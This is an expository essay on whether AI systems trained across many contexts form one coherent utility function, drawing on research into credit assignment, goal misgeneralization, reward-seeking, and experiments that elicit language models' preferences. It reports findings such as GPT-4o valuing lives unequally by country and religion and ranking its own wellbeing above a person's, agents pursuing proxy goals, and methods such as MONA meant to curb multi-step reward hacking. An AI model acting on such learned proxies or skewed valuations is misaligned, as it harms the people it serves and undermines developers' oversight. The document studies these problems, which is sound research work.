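A network can run short of capacity even if it can tell the contexts apart. Suppose the average reward in each context grows with the square root of the capacity devoted to it, and there are 10 units of capacity. If two thirds of the training tasks are coding tasks and the rest are support tasks, average reward is highest with 8 units for coding and 2 for support. But this split describes the system's skills. The system may be worse at support because it learned less about it, and still put support first when it has to choose.

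### Which results count for a decision

Contexts also affect each other through shared consequences, and in the shared-hour example these matter more than capacity. Let p be the probability that the system keeps the coding hour and q the probability that it keeps the support hour. Then

coding utility = p + 3(1 − q), support utility = q + 3(1 − p).

If training credits each decision only with the result of its own task, raising p by 0.1 raises the coding utility by 0.1 whatever q is. Training therefore pushes p up to 1, and q likewise, and both utilities end at 1. If training instead credits both decisions with the total utility, 6 − 2p − 2q, raising either probability by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.2. Training then pushes both probabilities down to 0, and both utilities end at 3. This example is theoretical, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the system.

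Training that credits each task separately doesn't maximize average reward here, since average reward per task is 1 at (1, 1) and 3 at (3, 3). It instead raises p + q, the expected number of hours kept. A developer who reads only the formula for J could miss this, because both methods use the same two rewards and differ only in which decisions they credit.

The essay *Partial Agency*, which presents its ideas as very rough, describes such learning as optimizing through one channel and not another. In a game, a player's strategy affects her payoff through her own actions and through what other players know of it, but a standard equilibrium requires her to optimize only the first effect. If one network keeps the hour with the same probability x in both tasks, the coding utility is x + 3(1 − x), where the first x is the coding decision and the second is the support decision. Training that counts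 only the coding decision's effect should raise x, while training that counts both effects should lower it, because the utility simplifies to 3 − 2x.

Researchers who train several agents together call this problem a social dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) defines a social dilemma as a game in which policies optimized independently fail to produce the best collective result. It adds that even modern training methods optimize only each agent's own return, which in such games isn't aligned with the group's welfare. The shared-hour example has only one system, but crediting each task separately trains it as if it were two agents.

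Some recent methods for training language models assign credit to a team as a whole. In *s³* (2026), eight teams of agents attempt the same problem, and everything a team's members write gets the same credit, based on how the team's reward compares with the average of the eight. Behaviour that distinguishes successful teams becomes more likely, while the effect of behaviour common to all eight cancels out. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on a collective reward without estimating who contributed what. According to its review of earlier work, most researchers treat a team reward as a weak signal for each agent, although agents trained only on a team reward have matched more elaborate methods on StarCraft benchmarks. If a developer treated the coding and support decisions as a team with a shared reward, pairs that released both hours would score 6 while other pairs scored 4 or 2,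 so training would favour releasing.

Collective credit is noisier than individual credit. Suppose 100 other tasks contribute to the total, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. The total has a standard deviation of 20, but releasing an hour changes it by only 2, so it takes about 100 trials to reduce the error to the size of the effect. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), simulated drones performed better with individual rewards than with a shared one at all five task densities tested. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of telling whether an individual drone had contributed. A developer might therefore prefer separate rewards because they make each task easier to learn, and overlook how the tasks affect each other.

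### Credit that stops at the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes and credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. For a language model, an episode may be one answer or one conversation. If the coding task and the support task are separate episodes, training by default credits each decision only with the result of its own task.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, makes this separation sharper. It samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. In the shared-hour example, every attempt at the coding task gets the same 3 units from a released support hour, so those units cancel when GRPO subtracts the average. The coding group's rewards don't include the 3 units that support gains from a released coding hour, because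 those belong to a different prompt.

Developers can also be wrong about the period over which training pushes a model to optimize. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes this period from what a designer thinks of as an episode. In one of its examples, whose details the paper is unsure of, a system learns by estimating how much reward follows each action. Suppose keeping an hour adds 1 to the current episode and releasing it adds 3 to the next one. The system can't see what it did last time, repeats its last action 90% of the time, and releases in half of all episodes. Episodes in which it releases then bring an average of 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, and episodes in which it keeps bring 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.3. Releasing therefore looks better, although keeping always adds 1 within any one episode. The system learns to help its later episodes only because it tends to repeat its last action.

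A second layer of selection can have a similar effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that a change in training can reveal it. The paper studies systems that improve their scores by changing the situations they will face, as when a recommendation system changes which users it has. It finds that population-based training, which trains many copies and keeps replacing the worse ones with the better ones, can lead to high levels of this behaviour. In the shared-hour example such selection would help, because a developer who trained 20 copies on separate rewards and kept those with the best overall record would favour any that happened to release their hours.

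*MONA* (2025) deliberately narrows the credit each action receives, to stop systems from learning multi-step strategies that raise reward in ways their overseers don't want. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For the coding task, the overseer could estimate that a released hour will bring 3 units of support and add that to the reward. Releasing the hour would then earn 3 and keeping it would earn 1, even though training still optimizes only the current step. The overseer also decides how much a unit of support is worth relative to a unit of coding. If she values it at less than a third of a unit of coding, the system learns to keep the coding hour.

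### How reward scaling changes the weights

To credit decisions with a total, training has to put coding and support rewards on a common scale. GRPO removes whatever scale they had. After subtracting the group's average, it divides by the group's standard deviation:

credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the developer multiplies every support reward by 10 because support matters more to her, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow tenfold, so the credit doesn't change.

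Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason. Nearly all answers to a very easy or very hard question get the same score, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the question extra weight. They call this a difficulty bias. Their version of the method, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, which preserves differences in reward size between contexts.

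Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the effect for answers that are simply right or wrong. Without the division, training raises the success rate s on each question. With it, and with large groups, training raises 2·arcsin(√s), a result they take from earlier work. The slope of this function is

1 / √(s(1 − s)),

which is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. An extra percentage point on the harder question therefore counts about 2.3 times as much. Their figures for groups of eight imply a smaller ratio, about 1.3, because all eight answers to a hard question are often wrong and the model then learns nothing from them. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the training signal that came from extremely easy or hard problems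 from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Such a change can reverse a trade-off between contexts. Suppose professionals make up 55% of the users of the network that can't distinguish them from beginners. Gentle comments lead to a correction 70% of the time overall and blunt ones 67.5% of the time, so gentleness has the higher average reward. But the average of 2·arcsin(√s) is about 1.99 for bluntness and 1.98 for gentleness, because the division gives more weight to the professionals' gain from 70% to 90%.

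GRPO thus resembles the proposal to settle moral uncertainty by giving every theory the same spread of values, and it has the same weakness. In GRPO, the spread depends on the answers the model happens to produce, so the relative weight of coding and support changes as the model gets better at either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another source of distortion besides scaling. It proves that when trainers discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, the estimated credit for a correct answer is biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

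### Raters with unstated differences

For many tasks no program can check the answer, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula gives each answer a score u and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. A difference of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, so the scores measure how much raters agree. If 95% of raters prefer one program to another and 60% prefer one tone to another, the score difference between the programs is about seven times the difference between the tones, even if the tone matters more to the people who care about it.

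*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the choices depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater was or which instructions she followed. It proves that the reward model then ranks answers by how often each would be preferred to a randomly chosen alternative. This is equivalent to the Borda count, the points system that gave 2, 1 and 0 points in the discussion of Arrow's theorem.

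In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom have high incomes. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2 units, but is preferred in only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from such data, however many comparisons it has, because each comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much.

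As with the points for tests and the queue, a third answer can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from raters who judge helpfulness and 40% from raters who judge harmlessness. The first group ranks a plain answer above one with a warning, and both above a refusal. The second group ranks the warning first, the refusal second and the plain answer last. The plain answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But with one point for each answer ranked below it, its average score is 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 and the warning's is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4, so the reward model puts the warning first. Without refusals in the data, it would have put the plain answer first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to choose an option that beats every other among the known faults that preference training inherits from voting theory. It also says the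 comparison with voting is limited, because candidates in an election are separate items on a fixed list, whereas a model can produce an enormous range of related answers and changes while developers are collecting the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset in which half of the comparisons judged helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of responses to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful:

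| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their alternative, which predicts a range of scores for each response rather than one number. A response that some raters would love and others would hate gets a wide range, and ranking responses by the low end avoids choosing it. This roughly halved the preference for harmful responses and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment measured what the reward models prefer, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently. Still, the standard model trained on both halves gave each response a single score and preferred the harmful one in a quarter of the pairs,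 because that score combined two standards with a weighting nobody had chosen.

### Objectives that value the future differently

Even a developer who chooses the weights deliberately may find that no ordinary reward can express them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers objectives that discount the future at different rates. His example is an agent that can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. If the agent adds the two objectives, the possible plans have these values on the first day:

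| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Strotz had shown that a constant discount rate keeps a person's plans consistent, but adding this agent's two constant-rate objectives together produces a discount rate that isn't constant.

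Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, to stay the same from one day to the next, and to be indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum with fixed weights. If the first objective has weight w₁ and keeps a fraction γ₁ of its value per day of delay, and the combined preferences keep a fraction γ, consistency over time requires

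w₁·γ₁ = w₁·γ and w₂·γ₂ = w₂·γ.

A reward that depends only on the present situation and action can combine two objectives with positive weights only if their discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, are equal.

Letting the weights depend on history solves this. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. If both weights start at 1 and the agent plays on the first day, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more before working is now worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 3 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective.

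This makes the agent consistent by having it act on the first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis doubts that later decision-makers should have to follow them forever, and proposes letting the old weights gradually fade. For a tester, the method adds another innocent explanation for an exchange rate that changes over time. The weights change as time passes, rather than in response to evidence as they did in the robot that served two owners.

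### The difference between the objective and what the system learns

So far we have assumed that training succeeds and the system maximizes its reward. But a system can also earn high reward in training by pursuing something else that is correlated with reward there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it were optimizing a different reward.

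Another of their agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. The training mazes hadn't distinguished an agent that pursues open chests from one that mainly pursues keys.

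One reward can even teach different goals to different parts of the same system. The agent in the coin game had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence did not noticeably change its estimates. All 114 times the actor reached the wall, it passed straight through. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although both had trained on the same reward for reaching the coin. Because only the actor chooses moves, an observer of the agent's behaviour would see one consistent aim.

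More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. The frequencies in the average-reward formula matter because real training maximizes reward only approximately. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end can still earn about 99% of the possible reward, and training that stops within 1% of the maximum may not change this behavior.

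*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes instead training a policy to minimize its largest regret across environments. Regret is the gap between the reward the policy gets in an environment and the most it could have gotten there. Under this objective, rare environments count as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not under the regret objective. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training with randomized environments, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret.

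These experiments used small agents with one task each. A system with many tasks could learn a different substitute for the trained objective in each one. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever it solves a user's problem. The model might learn to make tests pass in coding and to make customers say they are satisfied in support. If these results always coincided with solving the problem during training, the model would earn full reward while pursuing two aims. Those aims could then conflict and waste effort when a support request involves changing code, even though the developer specified one objective and credited every decision correctly.

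The shard theorist Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't expect reward to become a system's aim. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, she strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing and picking up rubbish, without necessarily making it want the button pressed. He argues that selecting for high reward doesn't change this, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. On this view, a single reward used in many contexts can strengthen different processes in each, so several utilities would be unsurprising.

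The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments to settle which algorithms those are. Turner first assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so reward couldn't strengthen them. But a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

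He has also described how varied training could favour it. A habit that is useful only for mazes or only for sonnets earns reward in just one of those tasks, but a tendency to think about what will be rewarded could earn it in both. A system that generalized in this way would have a single aim across its contexts, though not one that its developers wanted. A tester could detect this aim by offering the system a choice, in several contexts, between a finished task that earns no reward and an unfinished one that does.

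## Whether a language model's choices fit one utility function

Researchers can test whether a language model has a single utility function by asking it to make many choices and looking for one set of numbers that reproduces them. Suppose they ask it to compare running more tests, answering queued customer questions and improving the documentation, two at a time. The model may choose at random, picking tests over customer questions one day and the reverse the next. It may choose the same way every time but in a circle, picking tests over questions, questions over documentation and documentation over tests. Or it may choose the same way every time and follow one ranking.

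If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function fits its choices. A majority vote among three competing aims can produce such a cycle. Random choices are weaker evidence of competing aims than a cycle is, because the model may be indifferent or not understand the question.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models for choices of this kind. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking Earth. In each prompt, they presented two of these as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. They usually repeated each prompt ten times because a model's answers can vary by chance.

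The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about this way. The researchers began with random pairs, fitted utilities to the answers, and then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had come up less often. They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model answers "A" regardless of which outcome is labeled A, each outcome wins half the time and the pair counts as a tie.

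To allow for noise, they used a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly from one choice to the next, around a mean μ and with a variance σ². The chance that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so about 69% of the time.

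A stable circle fits this formula badly, since three means can't each be higher than the next all the way round. The closest fit gives the three options equal means and predicts an even chance for every pair, although the language model picks the same option from a given pair nearly every time. A model that chooses at random also gets equal means, but its choices do match that prediction. A tester therefore has to look at how decisive the choices are as well as how well the utilities fit.

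Counting circles helps too. Suppose a model departs from its usual choice 5% of the time, and the tester records one answer for each pair among three options:

| How the model chooses | Chance that the three answers form a circle |
|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 25% |
| In a stable circle, with 5% slips | about 86% |
| By one ranking, with 5% slips | about 5% |

For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found that the chance of circular choices was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the comparisons not used in the fitting. Most of the largest models' choices are therefore neither random nor circular.

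This leaves room for some conflict. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so 1% of those groups would still be about 207,000. Repeating the questions in those groups would show which circles are stable and which are one-off errors. Most outcomes on the list are also easy to order. A model with two aims that conflict over tone or computing time would still prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike under either aim, so a random sample of outcomes could show very few circles. Since every question has the same form, the results also can't show whether the model's priorities change between kinds of task.

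Grace argues that more capable systems come under pressure to be coherent, which could explain the trend with capability. But a small model may also misread the options or lose track of which letter labels which option, and its mistakes would count as inconsistent preferences.

### Lotteries, free answers and delays

Utilities fitted this way measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so their averages may not mean anything. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The gap was smaller for more capable models. It was also smaller for events whose odds the model had to judge itself, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For these events, the correlation between the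 gap and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Training can change a model's stated preferences without improving this match. After the researchers trained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, it agreed with the assembly on 90.6% of new comparisons, up from 73.2%, but it named its own highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%.

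To look for these utilities inside a model, researchers trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these predictions explained the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The model therefore contains information about how it ranks outcomes, although this doesn't prove that it uses that information to choose.

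One result suggests that a model's preferences could conflict over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which discounts steeply at short delays and less steeply at long ones. In larger models, this curve fitted better and a constant discount rate fitted worse. If GPT-4o applied the same curve afresh each month, it would sometimes plan to wait for a larger sum but then take a smaller, earlier one when it became available.

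### Exchange rates between lives

If one utility function covers several goods, it implies exchange rates between them. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

N is the number of lives, a sets how strongly utility responds to N, and b shifts the curve up or down. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

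A model that hardly responds to the number of lives can show an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly prefers one country to another. If two countries have the same a, one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other, where d is the difference between their b's. If d is 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.1. A reader therefore needs the slope of the curve as well as the rate to tell whether a high rate comes from a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of lives.

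### Option order and the missing neutral answer

Even the leading models in the experiment sometimes chose by position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it leaned towards "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Their evidence is that the utilities fit much better when the researchers average over both orders of the options.

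Averaging would also improve the fit if the position of the options biased the answers, whether or not the model was indifferent. An even split also doesn't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, although a tester could check by slightly improving one option and asking again.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of letting a model decline to choose between countries. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries, in both directions, at the same randomness setting as the original study. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in 100% of the comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format. Because they averaged ratings instead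 of fitting curves, their experiment tests the order of the countries more than the rate of 10 to 1.

A utility function that values all the countries' lives equally fits both sets of answers. When the scale has no midpoint, an indifferent model has to break ties, and it may do so by country as well as by position. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the neutral answer is only a learned response, since they point out that the model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. Testing unequal numbers of lives would help to decide between these readings. Suppose the options are to save nine American lives, to save one Japanese life, or to answer "no preference". The model should save the nine if it only uses country to break ties, but the one if it really acts on a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life.

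Khan and colleagues also found that models' answers to opinion surveys change with the format. They put 180 questions to five models and varied only whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model answered with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries when people answered the same questions. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

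Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long software-repair records. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated throughout. Both groups can be right, because a high correlation over 500 very different outcomes is compatible with unstable choices between similar ones. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each utility by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings would still have a correlation of about 0.92, but each wording would put about a third of the pairs whose true utilities differ by 0.2 in the wrong order.

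### Replications in 2026

*Utility Engineering* tested models that newer ones have since replaced. *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence in a wider range of models and with new sets of outcomes, so the finding doesn't depend on the original 500 descriptions. More capable models again had stronger preferences.

It is less clear whether the preferences guide action. One comparison of stated preferences with actual choices, reviewed in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found only moderate coherence. Zhou and Ackerman, whose work is also reviewed there, tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder, with no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between utility and behaviour. Its utilities come from thousands of forced choices for each model and type of outcome, and one of its checks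 is whether saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility. A model could pass that check and still not act on the utilities when it has work to do.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more demanding version of the check. It arranges variants of one outcome on a seven-step ladder and compares each step with 30 statements outside the ladder. Suppose a model always prefers saving 100 people to saving 10, but prefers saving 10 to a new park and the park to saving 100. These preferences form a cycle, which comparisons within the ladder alone would miss. If the model made these choices on every repetition, noise could not explain them.

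The exchange rates differ between models. The forum post *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* describes a rerun of the method on later models, in which only xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated people roughly equally across race and sex. The rerun's author believed this was deliberate. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable, which they attributed to overlapping training data. If Grok 4 Fast's equal treatment was deliberate, a developer can override that tendency.

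### Budget choices

Forced choices between pairs don't show how much a model would give up to get what it prefers. Economists measure this with budgets. Suppose an AI system has 12 units of computing time each day to spend on checking code and answering customers. On Monday a check takes 1 unit and an answer takes 2, and the system does 2 checks and 5 answers. On Tuesday a check takes 2 units and an answer takes 1, and it does 5 checks and 2 answers.

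On both Monday and Tuesday, the system could have made the other day's purchase for 9 units, with 3 to spare, but it didn't. If more checks and more answers are both better than fewer, no utility function over checks and answers fits these choices. Swapping the two purchases would have bought the same total of 7 checks and 7 answers for 18 units instead of 24.

The general rule also covers longer chains of choices. If a series of choices implies that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the system bought y. Economists call this the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey GARP exactly when some utility function fits them. This result isn't trivial, even though Shah's function can fit any behaviour, because the utility here has to depend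 on the goods bought and increase with their quantity.

An efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. It is calculated by shrinking all the budgets by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. In the example the index is 0.75, because the rejected bundle uses up the whole budget once it shrinks to 9. A system that obeys GARP scores 1, but *Revealed Rationality* warns that a system that violates GARP can also score 1 if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

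Passing the test is stronger evidence of consistent choices when there are more budgets. With only the two in the example, a system that divided its spending at random, with every split equally likely, would pass eight times out of nine. When *GARP-EFM* (2026) applied the test to 154 consumers who each faced 50 budgets, only 20 (13%) satisfied the axiom. A failure may come from careless choices or from a stable contradiction, so a tester should repeat the same budgets. A random chooser will spend differently the next time, while a system with a stable contradiction will again buy more of whatever costs more.

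For language models, the results are mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and treats the question as open for models after alignment training. It also questions whether the test applies to language models, since researchers have to treat the prompt as a budget and the model's text as a purchase. A model with consistent preferences could then fail the test by adding up prices wrongly. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes research in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences when making market-like choices, matching the trend in the forced-choice experiments.

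### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied random choice directly, and their results make the link with capability less simple. They wanted to know whether a capable model's failures would come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal or from behaviour that serves no goal. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

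Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every attempt fails in the same way and 1 if the errors are entirely random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about AI safety. Unless they noted otherwise, the researchers sampled at least 30 attempts per question.

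Error-incoherence was higher in all these settings when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. On open questions about AI safety, the answers themselves varied more when the reasoning was longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

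Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger networks' steps were more accurate on average but still unreliable.

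Averaging the answers from several attempts makes errors more consistent, because it leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by the number of attempts. The experiment with o4-mini confirmed this. If bias² is 0.32 and variance is 0.48, error-incoherence is 60%, but averaging eight attempts reduces it to about 16%. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

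### Criticism of "The Hot Mess of AI"

On the forum LessWrong, RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasizes its results selectively. In most of the experiments, he wrote, errors became more consistent as models got larger, or their consistency didn't change. In the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He also objected to the paper's definition of incoherence. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as highly incoherent, although it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

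A small calculation supports the objection to the definition. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times, is right 3 times and gives the same wrong answer the other 27. Error-incoherence is 10% if we measure error by squared distance, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues tried. If the model improves to 18 right answers and gives that same wrong answer the other 12 times, error-incoherence rises to 60%, even though every mistake is identical. This effect alone can't explain the result on reasoning length, because longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

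*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern but argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

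Two of the researchers replied in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The other apologized for the accompanying blog post, which they had revised, but defended the paper. He said two of its three main comparisons show more capable systems making less consistent errors, and that the link between error consistency and task length is very robust. He would prefer a model with almost no bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would be unlikely to persist from one attempt to the next.

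Another commenter found it implausible that models would become less coherent while companies train them to work on longer tasks. The researcher answered a similar point by saying that this training reduces the total error but does little to determine how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

None of this directly tests whether a model has one utility function. In the shared-hour example, the system keeps both hours every time. If the correct policy is to release them, all of its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0 even though its two aims conflict. A model that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A would also repeat itself perfectly. The measure can distinguish random choices from stable ones, but not a stable conflict between aims from the stable pursuit of one wrong aim.

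### Gains from rearranging the parts

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a measure closer to the Pareto test, based on how much more value an agent could get from the same parts if someone rearranged them slightly. The commenter suggested calling this relative coherence, and using absolute coherence for the ability to put many things together at all. A person who learns theorems from a textbook without connecting them to the rest of her mathematics gains ability but may lose relative coherence, because she now has more knowledge that she could be using better.

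The Pareto test gives only a yes or a no, but the proposal requires an amount. Measuring that amount as value would require a common scale for the agent's aims, which may not exist. The budget example measures waste in resources instead. The system could have completed the same checks and answers with 18 units of computing time rather than 24, so it wasted a quarter of the time it used, however checks are weighed against answers. With a language model, a tester could measure the minutes or computing time that a rearrangement would save with every task still done at least as well.

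By such a measure, a more capable model might waste a larger share of its resources than a weaker one and still achieve more. Another commenter pointed out that becoming more coherent also takes effort, which an agent may prefer to put directly into its goals. If so, a capable system could keep some of its conflicts for a long time, particularly those that waste few resources.

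## Whether a model's priorities stay the same across contexts

One ranking can predict nearly all of a model's choices within one type of outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, across seven models and four types of outcome. But each fit covered only one type, and every question asked for a choice between two outcomes. A model that ranks countries consistently when asked to compare them might still have different priorities when it repairs code.

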